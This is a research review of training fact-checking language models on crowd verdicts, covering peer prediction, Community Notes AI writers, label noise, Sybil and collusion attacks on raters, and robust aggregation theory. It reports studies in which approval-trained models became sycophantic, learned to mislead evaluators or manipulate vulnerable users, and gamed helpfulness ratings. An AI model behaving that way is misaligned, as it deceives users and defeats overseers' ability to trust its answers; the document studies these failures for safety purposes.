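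Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, used peer prediction to evaluate and train language models. Several models answer the same question, and a small model called the expert estimates how likely each answer is. The score for an answer $A_s$ depends on how much it helps the expert predict another model's answer $A_t$:

$$\log \Pr(A_t \mid A_s) - \log \Pr(A_t)$$

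The total covers all pairs of answers. The expert doesn't need to know which answer is right. The idea is that someone who has solved a tricky problem can often guess what mistakes others will make, but someone who hasn't solved it is less able to predict the correct answer.

The team first trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 50,000 deceptive answers, which made it less accurate. They then trained it on 120,000 pairs of answers to prefer the answer in each pair with the higher peer prediction score. This recovered most of the lost accuracy, although the expert that produced the scores was about one sixtieth of the model's size. Training on the direct verdicts of a 7-billion-parameter judge worked less well. In separate tests, such judges did worse than chance at detecting deception by models 5 to 20 times their size, while peer prediction still worked when the size gap was more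 than a hundredfold.

Only one of the four models that supplied answers for the training scores had instructions to deceive. In another test, a 7-billion-parameter expert scored the deceptive answers higher than the honest ones when at least two of four models were deceptive. A much smaller expert did better, but its results were mixed when three of the four were deceptive. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that their theorems don't cover collusion.

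The correlation between peer prediction scores and accuracy also varied widely by subject, from 0.80 for mathematics to 0.02 for humanities and −0.56 for general knowledge. This is discouraging for fact-checking, because most viral claims are closer to general knowledge than to mathematics. The 7-billion-parameter model was also more useful for predicting whether individual answers were correct as an ordinary judge (correlation of 0.24) than as a peer prediction expert (−0.16).

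Qiu and colleagues take the training result as evidence that the method holds up when a model is trained to raise its score. That seems premature, because the model learned from a fixed set of answers. A model that kept producing new answers and learning from their scores would have more chances to find empty answers that are easy to predict from each other.

### Votes weighted by money

Some systems give more weight to raters who have more money at stake, in the hope that they will be more careful. On Polymarket, a site where people bet on future events, anyone can propose the outcome of a bet by putting up a bond of about $750. If somebody disputes the proposal, holders of a cryptocurrency token called UMA vote, and those with more tokens have more influence.

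In March 2025, this process produced a "yes" result in a $7 million market on whether Ukraine would agree to a mineral deal with Donald Trump before April. CoinDesk (2025) reported that the market's probability of "yes" rose from 9% to 100% between 24 and 25 March, although there had been no official agreement. Many users suspected that a "whale", someone with a very large number of UMA tokens, had manipulated the vote. Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Polymarket suffers governance attack as whale manipulates Ukraine bet resolution; refuses refunds* states this as fact.

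Polymarket replied on its Discord server that the settlement was unexpected and had come too soon, since nobody had confirmed a deal. But according to CoinDesk, it denied that this was a "market failure" that would justify refunds. It stood by the UMA voting process and promised clearer rules.

A large vote for "yes" doesn't prove that the voter had bet on "yes", and the jump in price could reflect traders reacting to the proposed settlement. But at a probability of 9%, a bet that pays a dollar costs about 9 cents, so anyone able to decide the vote could make about 91 cents on each bet. Token holders do have a reason to protect the system's reputation, because a loss of trust could lower the value of their tokens, but this deters manipulation only if they would lose more on the tokens than they could win on the bet. If a system also pays voters for siding with the winning outcome, smaller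 holders have a reason to vote the same way as a large holder.

The vote was binding on who got paid, but its result was factually wrong, according to Polymarket itself. A developer who used settled markets as training labels would teach a model that Ukraine had already agreed to the deal.

### Raters who want a particular label

The theory behind these payments assumes that raters care only about being paid. Shnayder and colleagues state that the theory excludes someone who misreports a restaurant's quality to bring the restaurant more business. A better payment rule could change the behaviour of a rater who calls every claim false to save time, but the theory does not cover a campaign worker who wants voters to believe a false claim about an election.

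Miller and colleagues suggest making the payments large enough to outweigh the outside interest. In the Venus example, honesty is worth only about 0.044 points more than lying, so each point would have to be worth about $225 to outweigh a $10 gain from reporting "false". The payment for an honest "true" would then vary by more than $300, depending on what the reference rater said. Whoever runs the system usually can't tell which raters have an outside interest, so they would have to offer these payments to everyone.

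Larger payments also fail if the reference raters want the same false label, because the dishonest report then best predicts theirs. Volunteers who rate Community Notes for political reasons are unpaid, so the threat of losing payment can't deter them.

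## What a model trained on crowd verdicts learns to do

Even a crowd of perfectly honest raters makes mistakes. Suppose nobody lies, the aggregation rule works as designed, and a developer trains a model on the resulting labels. There is a fairly simple argument that the model will still learn to assert falsehoods:

1. Training makes a model more likely to produce outputs that match the crowd label.
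2. On some kinds of claim, the crowd label is usually wrong.
3. The model can learn to recognise those kinds of claim and to predict what the crowd will say about them.
4. So the model with the best training score gives the answer the crowd would accept, even when that answer is false.

Suppose 11 independent raters judge each of 1,000 claims. A hundred of the claims are popular health myths, such as the idea that sugar makes children hyperactive (controlled trials have found no such effect), and each rater has an 80% chance of believing each myth. The majority will be wrong on about 99 of the 100. On the other 900 claims, assume the majority is right 95% of the time and its mistakes follow no pattern.

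| | Answers that match the crowd label | Answers that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| Always gives the true answer | 856 of 1,000 | 1,000 of 1,000 |
| Gives the true answer except on the myths | 954 of 1,000 | 900 of 1,000 |

The model that repeats the myths scores almost ten percentage points higher, so training will favour it. A developer who tests both models on new crowd-labelled claims will also wrongly choose the one that repeats the myths.

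The first premise nearly describes training itself, although developers can add other rewards that favor different behavior. The other two premises can be false, because wrong labels don't always follow a pattern, and a model doesn't always learn the pattern when there is one.

### Random errors and shared errors

Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues (2013), in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, studied the case where chance flips labels at a fixed rate, whatever the example contains. They showed that a developer who knows the rate can cancel its effect. If 20% of labels flip in each direction, the developer replaces the usual loss with

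$$\frac{0.8\,L(y) - 0.2\,L(\bar y)}{0.6}$$

where $y$ is the label in the training data, $\bar y$ is the opposite label, and $L$ is the loss the model would get for its answer if that label were correct. When the label in the data is right, which happens 80% of the time, the formula applies as written. When it is wrong, the two labels swap places. Averaging over both cases, everything involving the wrong label cancels, and what remains is the loss on the true label. The model therefore gets, on average, the same training signal that correct labels would give, though it needs more examples because the signal is noisier. On one artificial dataset, these methods were over 88% accurate with 40% of the labels corrupted.

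The correction depends on the error rate being the same for all claims with the same true answer. In the health-myth example, 14% of the labels are wrong overall, but the rate is 5% for ordinary claims and 99% for the myths. Correcting every label for a 14% error rate doesn't help with the myths, because nearly all their labels give the same wrong answer. A developer who knew which claims were myths could reverse those labels, but would then have little need for the crowd's labels. A dataset with 40% random errors can therefore produce a more accurate model than one with 10% shared errors.

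Raters can make the same mistake because of an answer's format, whatever its subject. If they overrate answers with many citations, as users of Search Arena did, a model can learn to add irrelevant links to answers on every subject.

### Can a model do better than its labels?

A large language model's pretraining text probably includes articles that debunk the sugar myth. Training the model on crowd labels afterwards may only teach it that its task is to judge whether claims are true, and it may then answer from what it learned in pretraining.

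Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI tested a version of this idea in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). They had a small model label examples, often wrongly, and trained a much larger model on those labels. If the small model is right 60% of the time, and the large one would be right 90% of the time after training on correct labels, then a large model that reaches 75% has recovered half the gap. GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap on language tasks when it was trained on labels from a GPT-2-level model. Adding a term to the loss that rewarded GPT-4 for confident answers, even when they contradicted the labels, brought its performance close to GPT-3.5's. These models are now very old, but the result clearly shows that a model can become more accurate than the labels it was trained on.

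The results were much weaker at predicting which of two answers people would prefer, which is what a reward model does. Burns and colleagues also warned that human errors might be easier to imitate than a small model's errors. That seems right, because GPT-4's training text would have contained few examples of GPT-2's characteristic mistakes and an enormous number of people repeating popular myths.

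*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* later found that the improvement depends heavily on how much the larger model knows that its supervisor doesn't. This suggests that a model could improve on its raters' verdicts about the sugar myth, since it may have read about the trials when most of them haven't. An improvement is less likely for a rumour that started this morning.

A model can also have the right information and not report it. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates this with an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault while people watch through a camera. A thief steals the diamond and puts a picture of it in front of the lens. If the system's internal state includes the theft, it might answer questions about the diamond in two ways. A *direct translator* reports from the internal state that the diamond is gone. A *human simulator*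 works out what a person watching the footage would conclude, and answers that the diamond is still there. Both give the same answers whenever people judge the situation correctly, so training on those cases can't distinguish between them.

Crowd labels with shared errors make this worse. Christiano, Cotra and Xu were worried about training data that both kinds of model fit equally well, but in the health-myth example the labels favour the human simulator, because the direct translator loses a point on nearly every myth. Predicting human mistakes may be harder to learn than reporting facts, so training could still produce the direct translator if shared errors are rare. If only two of the 1,000 claims were myths, instead of 100, repeating the myths would gain only about two points, which might be too little to affect training. But a language model already has plenty of information about which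 myths people believe, so it may need to learn little more to predict their mistakes.

### Reinforcement learning from community feedback

Models that write claims raise the same problem. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (Li, De and colleagues, 2025) proposed training language models to write notes that people across the political spectrum would find helpful. Three of the paper's nine authors worked on Community Notes at X. The method, called *reinforcement learning from community feedback*, has three steps.

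1. A reward model predicts how raters with different viewpoints would each rate a draft note.
2. A program combines the predicted ratings into the intercept that the bridging rule would be expected to give the note.
3. That expected intercept is the reward, and training makes high-reward notes more likely.

An earlier project, *Supernotes* (De, Bakker and colleagues, 2024), had already built the first two steps. It trained a neural network on 2.1 million Community Notes ratings to predict how a given rater would rate a given note. For each of 100 posts, a language model wrote 100 candidate notes by combining notes people had already proposed. The network then simulated ratings from a jury of randomly chosen raters, and a program used them to compute each candidate's bridging score. After removing candidates with opinionated language or new links, the system picked the highest-scoring one.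 Participants preferred the selected notes to the best existing notes 75.2% of the time. They also found them more helpful than plain language-model summaries 61.5% of the time, which suggests that the simulated jury contributed something beyond good writing. The system used the scores only to choose among finished notes, not to train the language model.

The network's inputs are a numerical summary of the post's text, another of the note's text, and two numbers describing the rater. They don't include the contents of the sources. Two notes that differ only in whether a figure is correct will therefore have nearly identical summaries and nearly identical predicted ratings. A reward model built this way could teach a language model how an acceptable note sounds, but very little about which figures are right.

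A bridging reward can also favour notes that are true but evasive. One note on the false claim that Spencer Pratt got none of 24,000 new votes in Los Angeles might give the county's actual results. A vaguer note might say only that officials are still counting and totals may change, which is true but doesn't correct the claim. Suppose the reward model predicts that 95% of one side and 10% of the other would rate the first note "helpful", compared with 70% and 60% for the second. The second note gets the higher reward because the average of its two percentages is 65%, compared with 52.5% for the first. In the earlier simplified example, where notes needed an average of 60% to pass, only the second would appear.

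Li and colleagues acknowledge several of these dangers. They warn that models could become skilled at writing inaccurate notes that are persuasive and seem neutral, which they call "helpfulness hacking". They expect this risk to grow as models get better at assembling evidence for almost any claim. They also warn that notes might converge on one bland, inoffensive style, that a flood of notes could overwhelm the raters, and that people might stop writing notes themselves. Their suggested remedies include extra reward for stylistically new notes, tools that verify sources, and AI systems that argue for and against a note in front of its raters. These are proposals for research, so it is unclear how much they would help.

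The method can also be used to predict how a community will receive something, without treating that reception as truth. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) uses citations as community feedback and trains a model to predict which item in a pair will be better received. Such a forecast is useful as long as nobody mistakes it for a judgment about which result is correct.

### What X has deployed

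X has let outside developers run AI note-writers since September 2025, but people still do all the rating. The largest AI writer is X's own Community Writer, which produced 52% of the notes that reached helpful status in June 2026, according to *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026). All six authors work on the programme.

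The Community Writer drafts notes with two versions of Grok, a general language model from the same company. One version was specially trained on Community Notes data, using information about what people previously found helpful. That description would fit either reinforcement learning with a bridging reward or ordinary supervised training on successful notes, so it doesn't establish that X has carried out the 2025 proposal. In February 2026 X also introduced Collaborative Notes, which Grok drafts and then revises in response to contributors' ratings and suggestions. Keith Coleman described this as "continuous learning from community feedback", according to Engadget's *X's latest Community Notes experiment allows AI to write the first draft* (2026), but revising a note this way doesn't necessarily change the model's parameters.

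Even without any special training, the system selects heavily for rater approval. One model predicts which posts will end up with a helpful note, and the system skips most of the others in its larger feeds. Another version of Grok predicts whether raters will find each draft helpful and rejects those that seem unlikely to qualify. A third model uses incoming ratings to decide whether to delete a note, and can do so after only three. Of the about 683,000 posts in the largest feed in June 2026, the system kept 117,000, drafted notes for 77,000, submitted notes for 9,000 and got helpful status for 946.

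Some of these filters do check evidence. One compares screenshots of the post with screenshots of the cited pages, and if a note claims that a picture is old, the source must show exactly the same picture. But a model that predicts which posts will get a helpful note will tend to give low scores to posts like the Los Angeles ones, which never got one. This is milder than what the argument from premises implies, because the system adds no note instead of repeating the falsehood.

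X's quotas give every AI writer a reason to do the same. The quota depends on the writer's *hit rate*, which is roughly the share of its notes that raters find helpful minus the share they reject. According to Miller, Baxter and colleagues, a hit rate of 10% allows 50 notes a day and 20% allows 500. Doubling the hit rate can therefore raise the number of helpful notes minus rejected ones from about 5 a day to about 100. Notes about the 2024 US election reached helpful status less than half as often as other notes from the same period, so a bot that writes only about elections will struggle to earn a large quota.

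The developer of one election bot ran into this problem after having it also write about health to increase its output. Raters liked its notes on harmless subjects such as the causes of body odour, but reacted very badly to notes stating that COVID vaccines are safe or that ivermectin doesn't cure cancer.

### Approval and accuracy

AI note-writers are doing well by the raters' standard. R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* examined 31,464 notes that 24 AI accounts wrote between September 2025 and March 2026. Raters found 88.8% of AI notes with a final verdict helpful, compared with 68.5% of human ones. Among all notes, including those without a final verdict, 18.0% of AI notes and 8.9% of human notes reached helpful status.

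The second comparison is a little unfair to the human writers because about 18% of their notes argued that a post was fine, and X never displays such notes. All the AI notes argued that a post was misleading. Excluding the human notes that X never displays raises the human figure to about 10.9%, but the AI accounts still have a clear lead.

The 88.8% figure measures whether raters approved of the notes, though R Street Institute treats it as a measure of quality. Nobody checked the notes against ground truth. The figure also covers only about a fifth of the AI notes and 13% of the human ones, because the rest never received a verdict. Among them are notes that X's system held back because their early support was too one-sided, so the figure omits many of the disputed cases where approval and accuracy are most likely to differ.

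Approved notes could still tend to be accurate. Matthew Allen and colleagues (2024), cited by Miller, Baxter and colleagues, found that 97% of the notes they examined about COVID-19 vaccines were entirely accurate. But people wrote those notes, before X opened the system to AI writers. If an AI writer chooses its notes to win approval, approval may no longer be as good a sign of accuracy.

A field test gives some idea of what raters respond to. For *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) ran their own AI note-writer on X for three months and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. On a scale from 0 to 1, politically neutral raters scored the AI notes about 0.10 higher than the human notes. The difference was almost as large among left-leaning raters, but only about 0.01 among right-leaning raters.

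Raters could also tag what was good or bad about a note. On posts with both kinds of note, they praised the sources in 58% of favourable ratings for AI notes and 51% of those for human notes. In critical ratings, they tagged AI notes as argumentative or biased less often than human notes (15% against 22%), but as incorrect about as often (24% against 23%). AI notes received fewer critical ratings, so raters probably marked them incorrect less often overall. But the AI notes' advantage seems to lie more in tone and sourcing than in accuracy. Li and Bakker used off-the-shelf models with careful prompts, so their AI writer had this advantage without any training on its ratings. Training on approval would presumably push further in the same direction.

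Collaborative Notes provide similar evidence. In *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes*, De, Slaughter and colleagues (2026) studied 285 revisions in which Grok had adopted at least one suggestion. Revisions that adopted a challenge to the facts raised the note's bridging score by about 0.085 more than revisions that didn't, and the difference for formatting suggestions was 0.081. It made no significant difference whether a suggestion came with a link or could otherwise be verified. The sample is small and the suggestions weren't randomly assigned, but a model trained on these scores would be rewarded about as much for fixing the formatting as for fixing the facts.

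In R Street Institute's data, raters' most common complaint about AI notes was that they were unnecessary. Some rejected notes were accurate but treated a joke as a factual claim. Raters were arguably right to reject these, and their ratings could teach a model something about humour and context that a fact-checking database couldn't.

### Training on users' approval

The best-known failure of training on approval is an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI finished releasing on 25 April 2025. It made the model noticeably *sycophantic*, meaning that the model told users what they wanted to hear. It flattered them, confirmed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

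OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In OpenAI's early assessment, this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had been "holding sycophancy in check". The company also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, so we can't attribute the whole effect to the ratings. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, thought that using thumbs-up data at all was risky. OpenAI still considers the ratings useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong.

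Before the release, OpenAI's standard tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new model liked it. Some expert testers reported that its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy and released the model because users had responded well. OpenAI had trained the model partly on approval and then used approval to check it. A developer who trains a model on crowd labels and tests it on new crowd labels makes the same mistake.

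These users were judging their own conversations, often about themselves, and no rule required agreement between people with different views. A bridging reward, which requires such agreement, might have removed some of the flattery. A user who believes a conspiracy theory may like a model that agrees with it, but users who reject the theory wouldn't. A bridging reward wouldn't have reduced the kind of praise that everyone enjoys.

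Controlled experiments isolate the effect of training better than OpenAI's account can. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained models on human approval and then gave people a few minutes to check the answers. The models became better at convincing these evaluators but no better at the tasks, although nobody had instructed them to mislead anyone. The rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by 24.1% on questions about long texts and 18.3% on programming problems.

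In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained models on ratings from simulated users, some of whom were easy to manipulate. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving well with everyone else. This supports the third premise of the argument, because the models learned when a bad answer would earn a good rating. A test on average users could therefore miss the problem completely.

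El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, ran experiments closer to political fact-checking, training models to win over simulated audiences of voters, shoppers and social media users. In the election task, a 4.9% gain in vote share came with 22.3% more disinformation. On social media, a 7.5% gain in engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation. The simulated audiences were language models, and real voters might penalize false statements more or less than the models did. None of these experiments used a bridging reward, and repeating one of them with such a reward would be well worth doing.

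### A consensus theory of truth?

According to a *consensus theory of truth*, a claim is true because the relevant people agree on it, or would agree after enough discussion. Probably nobody who builds crowd labels believes this about the Great Wall of China. But when the crowd label is the only reward, the model gets the same reward whether the developer regards the label as evidence of truth or as its definition. In both cases, a correct answer counts as an error whenever the crowd is wrong.

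Most American geologists rejected continental drift until the 1960s. A model trained on their verdicts in 1950 would have learned to reject it too and, if used as a reward model, would have given low scores to the arguments that turned out to be right. This is worse when many people rely on the same model, because a correct but unpopular idea would get low scores wherever the model is used.

Defenders of community feedback can fairly reply that, at least for notes, a correction has to be acceptable to the people who believe the falsehood. Li and colleagues argue that people trust Community Notes because of who evaluates the notes, regardless of who writes them. They describe the system as showing where people with different perspectives agree, and they don't claim that agreement makes a note true. On this view, acceptance across groups is part of what makes a note good, so rewarding a model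 for it is reasonable.

This is a convincing reason to choose the most acceptable of several accurate notes, but not to reward an inaccurate note for being acceptable. The expected intercept rewards acceptability in both cases. A developer could fix this by checking each note's facts first, giving no reward to any note that fails, and using the bridging score only to rank the rest. The model could then learn tact from the crowd without learning its misconceptions. It might still prefer the evasive note about Los Angeles, unless the developer also checked whether each note addressed the claim.

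Somebody has to do the checking, and crowd labels were originally appealing because they avoided that work. Experts can't check every draft during training, so the developer would need a second model trained on trusted labels, and that model would also make mistakes. Many of the people the notes are meant to reach already distrust the experts who would supply those labels.

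## How many dishonest raters a rule can withstand

Payments can't deter everyone who wants a false label, so an aggregation rule has to work despite some dishonest ratings. How many it can withstand depends on how the dishonest raters behave.

*Careless raters* answer roughly at random, without reading. *Biased raters* give the answer that suits their loyalties, such as to a political party, and may well believe it. *Colluding raters* coordinate to produce a crowd label they have chosen. *Sybil accounts* are multiple accounts that one person or group controls but the system counts as separate raters. Calling careless and biased raters dishonest is a little harsh, but they aren't making an honest attempt to judge the claim either.

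### The threshold for a large vote

Suppose a share $b$ of raters always vote for the false answer, and the rest are independently right with probability $p$. The true answer then gets about $(1-b)p$ of the votes. Luck hardly affects a large vote, so the false answer wins when that share is below one half:

$$(1-b)\,p < \tfrac{1}{2} \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad b > 1 - \frac{1}{2p}$$

| Honest raters are right | Dishonest share that produces a tie | Dishonest raters per 100 honest ones |
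|---|---|---|
| 60% of the time | 17% | 20 |
| 70% of the time | 29% | 40 |
| 90% of the time | 44% | 80 |

The last column is the honest raters' margin of victory. If 100 honest raters split 60 to 40 for the true answer, 20 extra votes for the false answer produce a tie, and a 21st makes the false answer win.

The relevant $p$ is the honest raters' accuracy on the specific claim, and an attacker can choose a claim that confuses people. If only 52% of honest raters label it correctly, five attackers per 100 honest raters are enough to make the wrong label win.

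Careless raters split about evenly, so they can't reverse a large vote by themselves, but they do make an attack easier. If half of the non-attackers guess and the other half are right 70% of the time, their average accuracy is 60%, and the share of attackers needed to flip the result falls from 29% to 17%. Biased raters act like attackers whenever a false answer suits them. If 30% of raters always side with one party and the rest are right 70% of the time, every false claim that helps the party will win, even without coordination.

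### One person, many accounts

These thresholds are measured in accounts, and one person may be able to create thousands of them. Douceur (2002), in *The Sybil Attack*, studied this problem in computer networks whose members have no information about each other except the messages they exchange. If no trusted authority certifies identities, the only direct way to show that two accounts have different owners is to give them a test that one owner couldn't pass alone, such as solving two hard computing puzzles at once. But someone with ten times the computing power of the weakest honest member can pass as ten members. And unless everyone takes the test at the same time, one person can take it repeatedly under different names.

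Letting members vouch for newcomers doesn't prevent Sybil attacks, in which one person controls many accounts. If a new account needs five members to vouch for it, an attacker who already has five accounts can create as many more as they like. Douceur concluded that large systems without an identity authority will always be open to these attacks, except under unrealistic assumptions.

A rule that counts accounts therefore needs each account to cost something or to come with proof that it belongs to a different person. Suppose 100 honest raters are right 70% of the time, so that 41 fake votes are usually enough to make the wrong label win. If an account costs a dollar to set up, one person can reverse the label for $41. If each account requires a passport, the attacker needs about 40 accomplices. Passport checks also exclude people who don't have one and discourage people who want to stay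 anonymous. *Who Watches the Watchmen?* (Siddarth, Ivliev and colleagues, 2020) reviews alternatives in which members establish each other's identities through voting and vouching, without relying on government records.

Tournesol is a website where volunteers compare YouTube videos to decide which deserve a wider audience. Its founding paper, *Tournesol* (2021), describes a goal of one account per human but reports finding no reliable way to verify this at scale. The site instead trusts email addresses from organisations where an outsider couldn't easily create many accounts. *Solidago* (Hoang, Beylerian and colleagues, 2022) describes how trusted users can then vouch for others. It proves that with Tournesol's settings, one user's vouches can add at most four times that user's own trust, however many fake accounts the user vouches for.

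Accounts without any trust still get a small vote, but their combined weight on a video can't exceed 2 plus a tenth of the trusted users' total. If 50 fully trusted users have rated a video, a thousand fake accounts share 7 votes out of 57, or 12%. In a simple majority vote, the fake accounts would lose even if honest raters were right only 60% of the time. But if only five fully trusted users have rated the video, the fake accounts get a third of the total weight.

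### Claims that few people rate

Attackers who make up a small share of a platform's raters can still win a vote if they can all rate the same claim. Suppose a platform has 10,000 honest raters who are right 70% of the time. Attackers would need about 4,000 accounts to win a vote in which everyone took part. But if only 11 honest people rate a claim, their majority is wrong about 8% of the time without any attackers. Six attackers raise that to 69%, and ten raise it to 98%, after which they can use the same accounts on another claim.

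A platform can make this harder by assigning claims to raters at random, because six attackers among 10,000 people would rarely get the same claim. This works better with paid raters than with volunteers, who might ignore claims they didn't choose. Random assignment doesn't stop someone from creating thousands of Sybil accounts and waiting for enough of them to get the target claim.

### Raters who behave until it matters

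Learned weights work well against crude attackers. If a rater always gives the false answer, a few trusted labels will reveal this, and the Nitzan–Paroush formula will give that rater a negative weight.

A patient group of dishonest raters can exploit the same formula. Suppose its members research their answers carefully and get 95 claims out of 100 right, then lie together about the other five. Their measured accuracy is 95%, so each gets a weight of about 2.94, while an honest rater with 70% accuracy gets 0.85. If 100 such honest raters split 70 to 30 on a claim, the true answer leads by a total weight of about 34. Twelve members of the group can overcome that lead, whereas an unweighted vote would require 41.

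The weights here are accurate, since the group is right 95% of the time. But the formula also assumes that each rater's errors are independent of everyone else's, and this group's errors all fall on the same claims. A developer could cap every weight at 1, which would raise the number of attackers needed from 12 to 34 but would also limit the influence of real experts. The group presumably chose the five claims it lies about because they matter, so its 95 correct ratings for every five lies may not make up for the harm.

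Weights based only on agreement are easier to exploit, because colluding raters can raise their weights by agreeing with each other, as the three copiers did by accident.

*Users as Annotators* (2025) proposes a simple test for unvetted users. The system shows users two answers to the same question, one from a model known to be better, and gives more weight to users who prefer that model's answers. This should catch people who click at random. It is much less likely to catch someone who answers sincerely about cooking and programming but lies about one politician.

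### How much bad data a model can tolerate

Attackers who win some of the votes put wrong labels in the training data. Kearns and Li (1993), in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, worked out how many such examples any learning method can tolerate. In their model, an adversary replaces each training example with some fixed probability and can choose both the claim and its label. The adversary has unlimited computing power and knows the correct answers. For nearly every kind of learning problem, no method can guarantee an error rate below $\varepsilon$ if the adversary's share of the examples is

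$$\frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon}$$

or more. To guarantee 90% accuracy, the adversary's share must therefore be below about 9%.

The proof constructs two situations that produce the same training data. Suppose a tenth of all claims are about one rumour, and the developer knows only that these claims are either all true or all false. Among 1,000 honest examples, about 100 concern the rumour, and all of them are labelled "false". The attacker adds another 100 labelled "true". The training data would be the same if the rumour were true and the attacker had added the "false" examples. The model can therefore only guess, and if it guesses wrong, it will be wrong about a tenth of real claims. The attacker supplied 100 of the 1,100 examples, or 9.1%.

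More data doesn't help if the attacker supplies the same share of it. *Noise-tolerant Learning Near the Information-theoretic Bound* adds that the number of examples needed rises steeply as the attacker's share approaches the limit. Kearns and Li also found that if the attacker's share is below a quarter of $\varepsilon$, a model that fits a large enough set of examples as closely as possible will very probably reach the target. However, finding that model may take an impractical amount of computing.

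By contrast, learning methods can tolerate random label errors on many problems, as long as the error rate is below 50%. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025) calls such errors "benign" because they affect all examples in the same way. An attacker can instead put every error where it does the most damage. In the rumour example, an attacker who could reverse existing labels would need to reverse only 50 of the 1,000, instead of adding 100 false examples.

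Kearns and Li's limit is a worst case over every possible mix of claims, so an actual attack might do less harm. It also assumes that the developer has to take the training examples as given. A developer who knows which rater supplied each label and can ask for more labels has other ways to defend against dishonest raters.

### When a few trusted labels are enough

In *Efficient PAC Learning from the Crowd*, Awasthi, Blum and colleagues (2017) assumed that some raters are perfect and the others may answer however they like. If clearly more than half of the raters are perfect, a developer can train an accurate model with an average number of ratings per example that doesn't grow with the size of the dataset.

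If fewer than half the raters are perfect, the developer also needs an expert to judge a few claims. Suppose 40 of 100 raters are perfect. Whenever more than 60 raters agree, they must be right, because the 40 perfect raters all vote together and fewer than 40 people are on the other side. If the crowd splits more evenly on a claim, the expert judges it and the developer removes everyone who got it wrong. At most 60 raters remain, including all 40 perfect ones, so one trusted label from the expert is enough to give the perfect raters a majority on every claim. In general, if a share $\alpha$ of raters are perfect, the method needs at most $2/\alpha$ trusted labels, which is 20 if a tenth are perfect.

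Raters are unlikely to be perfect on contested claims. Awasthi and colleagues also considered a crowd in which at least half of the raters are good, meaning they are wrong on at most a share $\varepsilon$ of claims, and the rest are bad, meaning they are wrong on at least $4\varepsilon$. If $\varepsilon$ is 5%, two good raters disagree on at most 10% of claims, while a good rater and a bad one disagree on at least 15%. With enough questions, a developer can therefore use disagreement rates to identify all the good raters without any trusted labels.

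But the group that lies about five claims in 100 counts as good by this definition. Awasthi and colleagues acknowledge the related difficulty that all the good raters might be wrong about the same claims. The developer could then know who the good raters are without knowing which of their answers are wrong.

Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar (2016), in *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents*, studied a setting in which honest raters can make mistakes and can be a minority. The developer wants to pick out the best items from a large collection, such as the most accurate notes. A share $\alpha$ of raters are reliable, meaning that their errors are independent and that, on average, they rank the items roughly as the developer would. Everyone else can collude with full knowledge of how the reliable raters behave. Steinhardt and colleagues proved that a developer who personally rates a small number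 of items can still select items nearly as good as the best ones.

Without the developer's own ratings, this would be impossible. Suppose 30 of 100 raters are honest, and 30 colluders imitate them perfectly except that they have shuffled the notes, so that bad notes get the ratings that good ones should. The members of each group agree with one another equally well, so no calculation could tell which group is honest. But once the developer has rated some notes, only the honest group's ratings will match the developer's.

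A few checks are enough because there can't be many groups to choose from. The honest raters form a group of at least 30, and 100 people can contain at most three separate groups of that size. The developer only has to find the large groups and test each one, however many raters and notes there are. In practice, two raters may not have rated any of the same notes, so the algorithm looks for groups in the whole table of ratings instead of comparing raters in pairs.

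However, the theorem is a long way from being a practical recipe. If the developer wants the best share $\beta$ of the items, and will accept an average quality up to $\varepsilon$ below the best possible, the required ratings grow as

$$\frac{1}{\beta\,\alpha^3\varepsilon^4} \ \text{per rater}, \qquad \frac{\log(1/\alpha\beta\varepsilon)}{\beta\,\varepsilon^2} \ \text{by the developer}$$

If 20% of raters are reliable, the target is the best tenth, and $\varepsilon$ is 0.1, these come to about 12.5 million ratings per rater and 6,200 by the developer, before multiplying by the theorem's unspecified constants. Steinhardt and colleagues say the per-rater figure is probably higher than necessary.

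The guarantee also concerns average quality. If the developer selects 1,000 notes with $\varepsilon$ at 1%, ten of them could be completely false, and an attacker may care about only one. A group that rates nearly everything honestly would also pass the developer's checks. The best remedy is probably to check the claims attackers are likely to target. If a group lies only about elections, and 5% of claims are about elections, 100 trusted labels on randomly chosen claims will include about five useful ones, while 100 labels on election claims would all be useful.

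### Rules that make lying pointless

An aggregation rule is *strategyproof* if no rater can get a result they like better by misreporting what they want. Suppose five raters think a note deserves scores of 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8 out of 10, and each wants the final score to be as close as possible to their own. The average is 6, but the rater who prefers 8 can raise it to 6.4 by reporting 10. The median is also 6, and it stays at 6 if that rater reports 10.

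Strategyproof rules don't stop raters who want a false label from voting for it. A majority vote between "true" and "false" is strategyproof because voting for the label you want can only help it. A campaign worker who wants a false claim labeled "true" will vote "true", and this counts as an honest report under the definition because it matches the label the worker wants. Strategyproof rules do stop raters from gaining extra influence by exaggerating or voting tactically, which is useful when a model has to choose among many possible answers.

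Ordinary RLHF is vulnerable to tactical voting. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) recounts a result by Siththaranjan and colleagues, who showed that RLHF implicitly works like a *Borda count*, in which each option earns points for its place in each rater's ranking. Suppose three raters rank draft X first, Y second and Z last, and two others rank Y first, X second and Z last. With two points for first place and one for second, X beats Y by 8 to 7. If the two raters who prefer Y falsely rank X last, X drops to 6 and Y wins.

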